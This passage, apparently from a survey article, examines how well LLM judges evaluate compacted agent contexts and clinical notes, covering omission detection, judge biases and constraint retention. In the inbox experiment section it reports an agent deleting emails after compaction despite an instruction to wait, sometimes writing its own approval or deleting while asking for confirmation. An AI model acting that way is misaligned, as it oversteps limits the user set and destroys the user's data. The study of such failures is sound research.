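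Removing a fact was also harder than expected, because clinical notes are repetitive. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed verification. The final set has 500 pairs of notes, and the main evaluation uses 495 of them. In 202 of those pairs, the flawed note has added or altered content. In the other 293, a fact was deleted from the flawed note. The fact is completely absent in 150 of these, a fragment of it remains in 86, and it is still fully stated elsewhere in the note in 57.

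### Eight judges

The eight judges all use the same GPT-family model but differ in three ways. Some prompts ask only whether the transcript supports the note, while others also ask whether anything important is missing. The judge either answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either ask once or combine eight answers.

The main measure is *paired discrimination*:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties.

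One judge scored the note with a missing fact lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half, its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

A developer has only one note and no clean twin to compare it with, so the last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note on its own:

| Prompt asks about | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omission | Notes with omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
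|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and omissions | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
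| Support and omissions | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Fox and colleagues report scores of 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The lower end of the omission range is unsurprising because the first four judges were not asked about omissions. The other four scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, still far below their 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content.

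These judges also had to answer briefly and without reasoning first. On a subset of 151 pairs, a large reasoning budget raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model with the same prompt and minimal reasoning scored 0.68 on the full set, flagging 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the clean ones. The "near chance" result therefore applies to one model on a tight budget. The gap between detecting omissions and detecting added or altered content is more general, since the Gemini model scored 0.96 on the latter.

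### Why the usual fixes did little

Asking about omissions made the yes/no judges flag about four times as many notes with a missing fact and about four times as many clean notes, so they were not much better at telling the two apart. Replacing yes/no answers with scores lowered both rates. Asking eight times added 0.01 to 0.05 to paired discrimination on omissions. For all eight judges, AUROC on omissions was between 0.50 and 0.58, so no cut-off would have made them useful.

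Rewording the judge's instructions helped in one case. The researchers' own commercial judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%, but telling the judge to report significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The increase was a real improvement because the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1% throughout. That rate is still too high for routine use.

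The researchers also tried GEPA, an optimizer that runs a prompt on examples, has a model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. One rewrite gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but lost 2.3 points on 47 new ones. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The judge couldn't do this properly because it had no room to reason before answering. It flagged 23.0% of the notes that had an omission and 21.9% of the clean ones.

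### List the facts, then check each one

Fox and colleagues had designed a method on the same principle. It replaces one open check with many closed ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
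4. A model takes a second look at the facts marked absent, using quotes as evidence.
5. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They compared this pipeline with the GEPA prompt, now with a large reasoning budget:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
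| Notes with a restated fact flagged | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the developer sees | The missing fact and its grade | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches significantly more omissions and costs a tenth as much, but it doesn't identify what is missing. The difference in false alarm rates is less certain than it looks in the table, because the rates come from three and seven notes out of 112. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, but kept the rules fixed for the full evaluation.

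Most of the benefit comes from the closed checks. On the 151 pairs, a judge that gave a single score reached 0.57 on omissions without the fact list in its prompt and 0.63 with it. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79.

Averaging the verdicts loses much of this benefit. With about 38 facts, one missing fact lowers the average by less than three points, and even clean notes averaged only 95.3% coverage, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. A compaction rubric that averages over many items would have the same weakness, because losing only the instruction "delete nothing until I confirm" would barely lower the score.

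Checking coverage does little to catch invented content, because adding a false statement to a note removes nothing from it. The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.66 on added or altered content, so a developer would need a second judge to catch these errors. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, likewise uses separate controls for omissions and hallucinations.

Both the pipeline and the single prompt fail to catch an omission when the note still states the fact elsewhere. For example, a note may no longer record an examination finding under "Examination" but still mention it in the doctor's overall impression. In 55 of 61 such pairs in the full set, the remaining statement was under a different heading. Such an omission could matter to a doctor who reads only one section, but it probably matters less for compaction, because the agent receives the whole summary. Without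 these 57 notes, the pipeline catches 31% of omissions and the single prompt 44%.

### Which omissions matter

The pipeline's rule depends on the grades in step 2, and models don't agree well on what is critical without written criteria. Two generations of one model family graded the same 171 items without such criteria and agreed on 66%. Chance alone would produce about 59% agreement, so kappa was only 0.177. Of 52 items that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

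The researchers then wrote a rubric in which a fact is critical if its loss could plausibly change what the next clinician does or would remove a safeguard, supporting if its loss only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. With this rubric, kappa was 0.662, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the second test used two different model families and 683 items. When the researchers used the rubric in a test closer to the original, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, which is still a large improvement. An independent clinician who applied the rubric to 12 findings gave the same grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three.

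A physician co-author checked the pipeline's grades for ten facts that had triggered a flag. The physician called one fact critical when grading blind, and six after seeing the model's reasoning. The blind result is better evidence because people tend to be persuaded by reasons they read. All ten facts were rated at least supporting in the final grading, so the flags pointed to real content but often exaggerated its importance.

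The rubric's first question would also work for agents: could losing this item change what the agent does next? Maya's instruction would clearly be critical, and the search that timed out usually wouldn't be. A filter like this is necessary because nearly every summary omits something.

### What physicians caught

People miss omissions too, but perhaps not more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of both the planted omissions and the planted false statements. In the review study behind *CARE*, clinicians who could read the source found 50.4% of omissions. These tasks differ from judging clinical notes, and Fox and colleagues did not test people on their own pairs, so nobody knows whether a physician would do better than the pipeline.

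The researchers asked the physician author to settle ten cases in which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed. The physician did not know which output came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The physician had designed the test, and in six of the ten cases the pipeline had identified the fact that the researchers had removed, so the physician was mostly confirming that the removal had worked.

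### Other studies of omissions

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found similar results for chatbot answers to medical questions. Their judges separated complete from incomplete answers with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.66. Examples and more detailed rubrics made the judges flag more answers but didn't improve the separation. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason in only about a quarter of cases. In one case, a chatbot answering a question about weightlifting in pregnancy didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The clinician noticed this omission, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop and seek care.

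Chatbot answers have no source transcript to compare them with, so these judges had to know what a good answer contains. On one dataset, a model wrote a checklist for each question and the judge checked each item, but AUROC stayed at 0.50 to 0.51, about chance. Listing and checking therefore seems to help only if the list is right, and it is much easier to write a correct list from a source.

The listing step can be unreliable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. The largest model in their main series had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging the words one at a time and 0.48 when listing the matching ones. With reasoning, this kind of gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.1. The researchers also had models review answer keys, and report that the models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as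 often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms, the difference is about threefold (0.30 for added items and 0.09 for missing ones), and the true figure for missing items could be zero. The researchers' explanation is that a reviewer can question an item on the page, but must produce the whole list again to be sure that nothing is missing.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026), a mental-health chatbot study, is weak evidence against the view that omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations. According to Fox and colleagues, it found better F1 scores for omissions, but F1 depends on how common an error is. In one of its datasets, 51% of answers had an omission and 24% had a hallucination, so a judge that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.68 for omissions and 0.39 for hallucinations without being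 able to detect either. The classifiers that Hussain and colleagues trained themselves did better on hallucinations (0.72 and 0.85 on the two datasets) than on omissions (0.59 to 0.64).

### Do the results apply to agents?

Results are likely to be worse for agents. Much of what a patient and doctor say in a short consultation belongs in the note, but an agent's history is much longer and mostly tool output, so the few items that matter later are harder to find. Facts in an agent's history also go out of date. If a list contains a database failure that the agent has since fixed, the closed check will penalize a summary for correctly leaving it out.

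Cut-offs don't transfer well even between sets of clinical notes. When Fox and colleagues ran their methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt. Some of these false alarms were probably real omissions that earlier reviewers had missed. With a new cut-off that held false alarms to 5%, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a verified omission. A developer would have to set the cut-off using their own agent's summaries.

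Some of the most important items, however, are easier to list for an agent than for a consultation. The log labels each user message, so software can collect everything Maya wrote without searching the tool output. A model can then extract her instructions from a few hundred words. The log also records which files the agent changed. Checking these items takes little compute because the judge reads only the list and the summary, as in Wang and colleagues' closed check for side constraints. Once an instruction is on the list, the program could also copy it word for word into the compacted context instead of relying on the compactor to keep it.

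It is harder to list what the agent worked out for itself, such as why it rejected an approach or which lead it had only half checked. A model has to find these in the history, and the clinical results suggest it would often fail. Suppose 200 of 1,000 summaries lack something critical and the pipeline does as well as it did on the constructed notes. It would flag 79 of the 200, along with 22 sound summaries. Of the 899 summaries it passed, 121 would still lack something critical. A flag would therefore be well worth investigating, but a pass would only reduce the risk of a critical omission from 20% to about 13%.

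## Do judges' scores depend on things other than quality?

A judge that overlooks an omission can give a good summary and a bad one the same score. Judges also sometimes score equally good summaries differently because one came first in the prompt, was longer, or came from a model related to the judge. Some of these effects cancel when a developer compares two compactors with the same judge, but others favor one compactor.

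*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on summaries. Four open models summarized 200 science articles from The Guardian, and four model judges compared the summaries in pairs. No human rated the summaries, so the study can show that a judge's verdict depends on something irrelevant, but not which summary was better.

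### Which summary comes first

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge the same two summaries in both orders. Suppose a judge compares compactors X and Y on 100 histories and has to pick a winner each time:

| Result over the two orders | Histories |
|---|---|
| X wins both times | 35 |
| Y wins both times | 25 |
| Whichever summary comes first wins | 30 |
| Whichever summary comes second wins | 10 |

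If the developer always puts X first, X wins 65 of the 100 comparisons (35 that it wins in either order and 30 that it wins only when first). If X always comes second, it wins 45 (the same 35 and 10 that it wins only when second), and Y looks better. Using both orders gives X 55% of the wins and removes the advantage from position, but the judge made the same choice in both orders in only 60 of the 100 cases.

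The judges in the Guardian study reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places. They usually favored the summary closer to the article. With the article at the top of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 26%. Because the favored position can change with the article's placement, a developer can't just look up which position a judge favors and correct for it.

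In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open judges compared chatbot answers, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. Random variation can't explain a reversal rate above 50%. If each verdict departs from the judge's usual choice independently with probability p, the verdicts from the two orders disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5.

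*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), by contrast, calls position bias negligible. It measures the bias as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, and finds no more than 0.04 for any of five judges. This test is easier to pass because the two answers in each pair were identical and the judge could declare a tie. Reversals in opposite directions also cancel out in this score. When GPT-OSS-120b read the summaries before the article, in both orders it picked whichever summary came first for 11.3% of pairs and whichever came second for 12.3%. Almost a quarter of the pairs therefore had no stable winner, but the difference is only 0.01 on Soumik's scale.

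Scoring one summary at a time, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem but introduces a similar one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favor scores at particular positions in a rubric's list of options. Randomly reordering the list a few times reduced this error for most models.

### Letting the judge call a tie

Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges choose by position when they can't tell two summaries apart. They tried two remedies, an "Equal" option and reflection. In reflection, the judge first writes a separate analysis of each summary without naming a winner, then compares the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency.

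Adding the Equal option to a simple question about which summary the judge preferred increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. Disagreement now includes cases with a winner in one order and a tie in the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, it rose from 53% to 70%. The judge almost never chose Equal in that setting, so the new wording alone shifted its choices.

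The two remedies worked better together. The table shows disagreement between the orders, and in the last column how often the same summary won both times:

| Judge | Article | Simple question, no ties | Four criteria, no remedy | Four criteria, both remedies | Same winner, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | First | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Last | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
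| GPT-5-mini | First | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Last | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | First | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Last | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Last | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

Zarei and colleagues report that the combination reduces disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the four criteria without either remedy. However, that baseline was worse than the simple question in seven of eight settings. The combination does better than the simple question in seven settings and worse in the one in the first row.

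Much of the improvement comes from ties, since with both remedies the judges called half to two-thirds of the comparisons equal in both orders. Those ties may be correct for fluency and coherence, because current models all write well. But the median disagreement was still 42.7% on informativeness, compared with 4.0% on fluency. Informativeness, meaning how much of the important content a summary preserves, is the criterion closest to what an agent needs. The judge also reuses the same written analyses in both orders, so a mistake in one analysis can produce two wrong verdicts that count as consistent.

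Soumik's study gives some evidence that such remedies also make verdicts more accurate. It combined order swaps with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and recorded a tie when the verdict changed with the order. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers with human labels, agreement with the humans rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for the other three judges were smaller and less certain.

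### Length and formatting

In the Guardian study, judges comparing first drafts preferred the longer summary 74% of the time. The researchers then had each model revise its summaries until their word counts were within 10% of the target, and that figure fell to 57%.

Some of the 17-point drop may reflect differences in quality rather than the judges' preference for longer text. One of the four models, GLM-4.5-Air, typically wrote only 23% of the requested length, and it took part in half of the comparisons. A summary that short has to leave out a lot, so the judges may have been right to prefer the longer one.

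Soumik separated the two explanations with constructed pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new content. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With so few pairs, the last two differences could be chance. In another 25 pairs, one answer was cut short, and every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So all five judges rewarded real content, but at least two also rewarded padding.

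A developer could run the same test on compacted contexts by padding Maya's summary with sentences that repeat the newsletter count in other words. If the score rises, the judge rewards length. The second half of the test, which removes one instruction from the summary, would be harder for the judge than Soumik's version, because a missing instruction is harder to spot than an answer that breaks off.

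This matters for results like Factory's, where one method's summaries were twice as long as another's. *CompAct-Bench* gave every compactor the same length, so its results show which one uses the space best. Comparing products at their normal lengths is a different test. In that test, a longer summary's extra content is a real advantage, so the developer should keep it and report how many tokens it uses.

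Formatting had an even larger effect. When the content was the same, four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred text with markdown headings and lists to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Two people who rated 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. Some compactors write their summaries under fixed headings and others don't. Converting all summaries to one format before judging would remove this difference.

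### Judges and their own model family

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognize and favor their own text. Later work extends this finding to text from other models in the same family. The effect is easy to mismeasure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better.

Awuni and colleagues worked around this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. They used four open model families, and no judge rated its own output. For each family f,

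lift(f) = support for f's answers from f's judge − average support for them from the other judges,

where support is the share of wins, with half a point when the two orders disagree. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers a support of 49.7%. This looks impartial, since it gave the other three families 50.1% on average. But the other judges gave Yi's answers only 42.1%, so the lift is 7.6 points. Qwen's judge gave its own family 62.0% and the others 46.0%, which looks like strong favoritism. Most of that gap reflects quality, though, because the other judges also gave Qwen 54.4%. Its lift is 7.6 points as well. Gemma's is 8.4 and Llama's 3.4.

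Judges can favor answers from their own model family even when the writer isn't identified. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word in an answer from its own family as to each word in another family's answer. Adjusting for this familiarity removed 61% of the family effect, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity is the cause. If it is, that would explain why *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias in a comparison of medical answers.

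Not every judge has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly at all in older Claude models, and in reverse in Llama 3 8B. Zarei and colleagues found none in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries. Its verdicts on its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the other judges'. The margin of error is roughly three points, so a lift like Gemma's should have been visible. But two of the three other judges also come from OpenAI, and if they share a preference for GPT-OSS-120b's text, the comparison would not reveal it.

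In Factory's evaluation, the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's compaction method came last, so a preference for OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain that ranking. Such a preference could still have narrowed the gap between OpenAI's method and the others. Using judges from several model families helps, but the choice of families matters. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

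### Overlap with human summaries

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries of about 100 words with model-written ones of similar length. Nine small judge models, with up to about 12 billion parameters, saw each pair in both orders. They rarely chose the human summary. The fewer words and phrases the two summaries shared, the more often the judges chose the model's. When the two were very similar, the judges usually chose based on position.

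This may not be a bias, because nobody checked which summaries were better. A summary that shares few words with the human one probably also differs in content, which gives the judge a reason to prefer one over the other. But the judges also favored summaries from a model with only 1 billion parameters, which is hard to explain by quality. The earlier finding that GPT-4 scored model-written summaries higher even where people preferred human ones also suggests a bias.

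Few evaluations of compaction include a human summary, but the effect could matter if a developer compared a compactor with human-written handover notes. It might also favor a compactor that rephrases the user's words over one that copies them, though Fang and colleagues did not test that.

### Asking the same judge twice

A judge may give a different verdict when it is rerun with nothing changed. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open judges three times each on SummaC, a benchmark that asks whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Self-agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy is calculated separately for consistent and inconsistent summaries and then averaged, so guessing gives 50%.

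| Judge | Self-agreement | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote recovers one to three points but costs three times as much. Turning off random sampling makes a judge repeatable, but the developer gives up the gain from voting. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that it hurts the judge's accuracy, but the loss compared with a single run with sampling on is 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the normal variation between runs.

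Some judges give different verdicts on the same prompt even at the most deterministic setting. Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts three times. When a judge picked a winner in both of the runs being compared, its verdict changed 2% to 4% of the time for the two judges that don't reason before answering, and 11% to 15% for the two that do. The judges' overall rates of order reversal changed much less, by 1 to 6 points, because individual changes largely cancel out over hundreds of pairs. A developer can therefore trust an average over many summaries more than a verdict on a single one.

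Running the judge repeatedly doesn't correct for the effect of the prompt's wording. Adding an "Equal" option changed between 10% and 24% of verdicts, even among cases where the judge picked a winner both with and without that option.

### Testing judges without human labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses order swaps to test judges without human labels. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The first measure is the share of pairs that got conflicting verdicts in the two orders. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, for example, at least one verdict must be wrong. Correct verdicts always form a consistent ranking, so the second measure can't be larger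 than the number of errors.

When the six answers came from models of very different strength, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When all six came from one model, the rates rose to 25% and 44%. Comparisons between good compactors, or between two versions of one prompt, probably resemble the second case.

More consistent judges tended to make fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. But consistency tests don't detect every bias, since a judge that always picks the longer summary would pass both consistency tests perfectly.

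Feng and colleagues also tried several remedies. Having the judge write a rubric once per question and reuse it for every pair reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. Panels of three different models produced 2% to 13% fewer conflicting verdicts than their best member. Letting copies of one model debate usually made things worse.

The researchers argue that people are not a gold standard either, since human verdicts conflicted on 15% of the easier pairs and 33% of the harder ones. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures measure disagreement between people and are weak evidence of whether one person would give the same verdict twice.

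### Harsh judges and hard cases

Teachers who grade the same essay can differ in how strict they are, and so can judges. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, separated strictness from quality in the scores that 17 open models gave to SummEval's 1,600 news summaries. They used a statistical model from educational testing:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ,

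where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ the difficulty of moving up from score c. A judge with a high ρ gives everything lower scores. This does no harm when the judge ranks two compactors, but it matters with a fixed cut-off. In Chen and colleagues' system, which accepts a summary with an average score of at least 7, a stricter judge would send more sound summaries for repair.

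After accounting for these factors, Cong and colleagues measured how far the actual scores were from the predicted ones and treated large deviations as a sign that a case is hard to judge. Models and people agreed moderately on quality (a rank correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all on which cases were hard (0.09). Using only the experts and the larger models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for difficulty at 0.09.

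Consistency with the source was hard for models to judge in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will be reliable on cases that people find easy. Some consistency cases were hard only for the models. The numbers of digits and negations, both common in agents' summaries, were among the most useful predictors of these cases, though the predictions were weak (an AUROC of 0.63). The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave differently.

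### What the judge computes but doesn't report

A poor score doesn't always mean that the judge missed the problem. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, recorded the internal activations of two open judges just before they scored SummEval's summaries. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of those activations. The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 summaries that the classifiers had not seen, as Krippendorff's alpha:

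| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: activations | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The classifiers did better in seven of eight cases, but the comparison favors them because, unlike the judges, they learned from the experts' ratings. The fluency result is probably partly due to the judge's strictness. Alpha is lower when a judge is consistently stricter than the experts, and the rubric required text without formatting problems, although SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. A classifier can learn to correct for this difference. When the researchers applied the same kind of training to the judge's own output, the gap narrowed but did not close.

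The result suggests that a developer with a few hundred expert ratings could improve a judge more by calibrating it than by rewording its prompt. Reading activations requires an open model, and the study doesn't show that the judge uses these features when it scores.

### Designing a fair comparison

The table shows what each effect does when one judge compares two compactors, and which design choice addresses it.

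| Effect | Result of the comparison | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the prompt | Favors one side unless the order varies | Show every pair in both orders |
| Order of the rubric's scores | Distorts both sides, perhaps equally | Reorder the options a few times |
| Length and formatting | Favors the longer or better-formatted summary | Same token budget and format |
| Model family | Favors the compactor related to the judge | Judges from several families |
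| Overlap | May favor model-written text over human text | Check against human ratings |
| Random variation | Mostly averages out | Many summaries, repeated runs |
| Severity | Cancels, except with a fixed cut-off | One judge for all summaries |

Nobody seems to have measured these effects on agents' compacted contexts. A news article is far shorter than an agent's history, and the advantage of the summary placed next to the source might grow or disappear when the source is 100,000 tokens long. It is also unknown whether a judge with all these corrections would be better at picking the summary that lets an agent finish its task. The summaries from *CompAct-Bench* would be a good test, because the researchers already know which ones the agent succeeded with.

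## Does keeping information mean the agent will act on it correctly?

Even a judge that had none of these biases and caught every omission would only be grading the summary, while Maya wants to know whether her agent will wait for her. Wang and colleagues measured both retention and compliance, first in an inbox much like hers and then in a larger test suite called CONPACT. On average, agents comply more when the summary retains more. Retention is a less reliable guide to compliance in individual sessions, because agents often obey a rule the summary has lost and sometimes break one it has kept.

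### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues gave an agent a mailbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The mailbox held about 157,000 tokens and compaction started at 100,000, so the agent lost its history partway through the job. A script then prompted it to continue but never approved a deletion.

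The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. When the script repeated the rule in its first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In some of these it wrote its own statement of approval, or asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

The published counts are enough to work out how well retention predicted the deletions when nobody repeated the rule:

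| | Deleted emails | Deleted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the rule | 2 | 23 |
| Summary lost the rule | 28 | 47 |

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the rule was missing from its context and 8% of those where it was present. A retention check would have flagged 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. It would also have flagged 47 sessions without deletions, but a developer should probably want those warnings too, since the agent complied without having the rule in its context.

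These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 runs with five different phrases, such as "Go on". Only five different summaries kept the rule, and "none before compaction" means none in 20 runs. The researchers also had no comparison with an agent that kept its full history, because the whole mailbox would not have fit in the model's context window. An agent may be more likely to start deleting near the end of the inbox, whether or not its history has been compacted. The sessions with the repeated rule are better evidence that losing the rule mattered, because they started from the same summaries and mailboxes and had fewer than half as many deletions.

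### Fifteen constraints and a choice of two responses

CONPACT covers five types of side constraint, with three examples of each:

| Type | Example | Test request | Complies | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Draft emails, but let me send them | Email Sarah that I'll be late | Writes a draft and stops | Sends the email |
| Information | Never include my name | Write me a cover letter | Leaves the signature blank | Signs with the user's name |
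| Process | Search the web before answering | Who is William Shakespeare? | Searches first | Answers from memory |
| Preference | Use metric units | How tall is Mount Everest? | 8,849 meters | 29,032 feet |
| Output | Use bullet points only | Explain photosynthesis | A list | Two paragraphs |

Wang and colleagues added each constraint to the first user message of 50 histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, GPT-5.4 did the closed check for retention. They prompted it to accept a paraphrase, reject "vague thematic similarity", and ignore whether the agent had obeyed. To test compliance, they gave a model the compacted context and the test request and had it choose between the two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

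The compactors retained 17% of the constraints on average, but this figure combines very different methods. One method keeps only the last five turns, so it drops the first message by design. Another, LLMLingua-2, deletes words until about 500 tokens are left. Both retained almost nothing. Four pairings of an open model with a summarization prompt averaged 9%. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, on histories of about 220,000 tokens, and its results varied enormously:

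| Setting | Compaction prompt | Retention | Compliance | Compliance with the rule added after the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Pi | 98.0% | 85.7% | 99.0% |
| Tool use | Pi | 88.4% | 87.7% | 99.6% |
| Tool use | Anthropic | 53.7% | 72.3% | 98.9% |
| Chat | Anthropic | 28.3% | 64.9% | 95.0% |
| Research | Anthropic | 26.0% | 60.3% | 97.0% |
| Chat | Pi | 6.7% | 56.8% | 94.0% |

Pi's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which probably explains the results in the top two rows. That section did not help in chat, where the researchers had built each history from over 100 separate conversations.

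Across these rows, compliance almost always rises with retention, so a developer choosing between compactors could learn a lot from the retention rate alone. But high retention does not guarantee compliance. In the top row, the compactor lost only 2% of the constraints, yet 14.3% of the responses broke one. Even if every lost constraint led to a violation, the model also broke about one in eight of the retained ones. It almost never broke a constraint that came directly after the summary, so it was able to understand and follow the rules.

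### Effective retention

A compliance rate of 60% sounds like partial success until one knows that a model with no rule to follow would score about 50%. Wang and colleagues correct for this with *effective retention*:

effective retention = (compacted − without constraint) / (upper bound − without constraint)

All three terms are compliance rates. "Compacted" is the rate when the constraint was in the history before compaction. "Without constraint" comes from the full history with no constraint in it, and the upper bound from a summary with the constraint added at the end. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, the rates in the tool-use setting were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%:

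(60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3 ≈ 0.28.

By this measure, compaction preserved a little over a quarter of the constraint's possible effect. The best result for any open compactor in the other two settings was 0.15.

A score of 1 is supposed to mean that compaction lost nothing, but no compaction at all would score far below that. With the constraint still in the full history, compliance in the tool-use setting was only 65.1%, which gives

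(65.1 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 19.0 / 52.3 ≈ 0.36.

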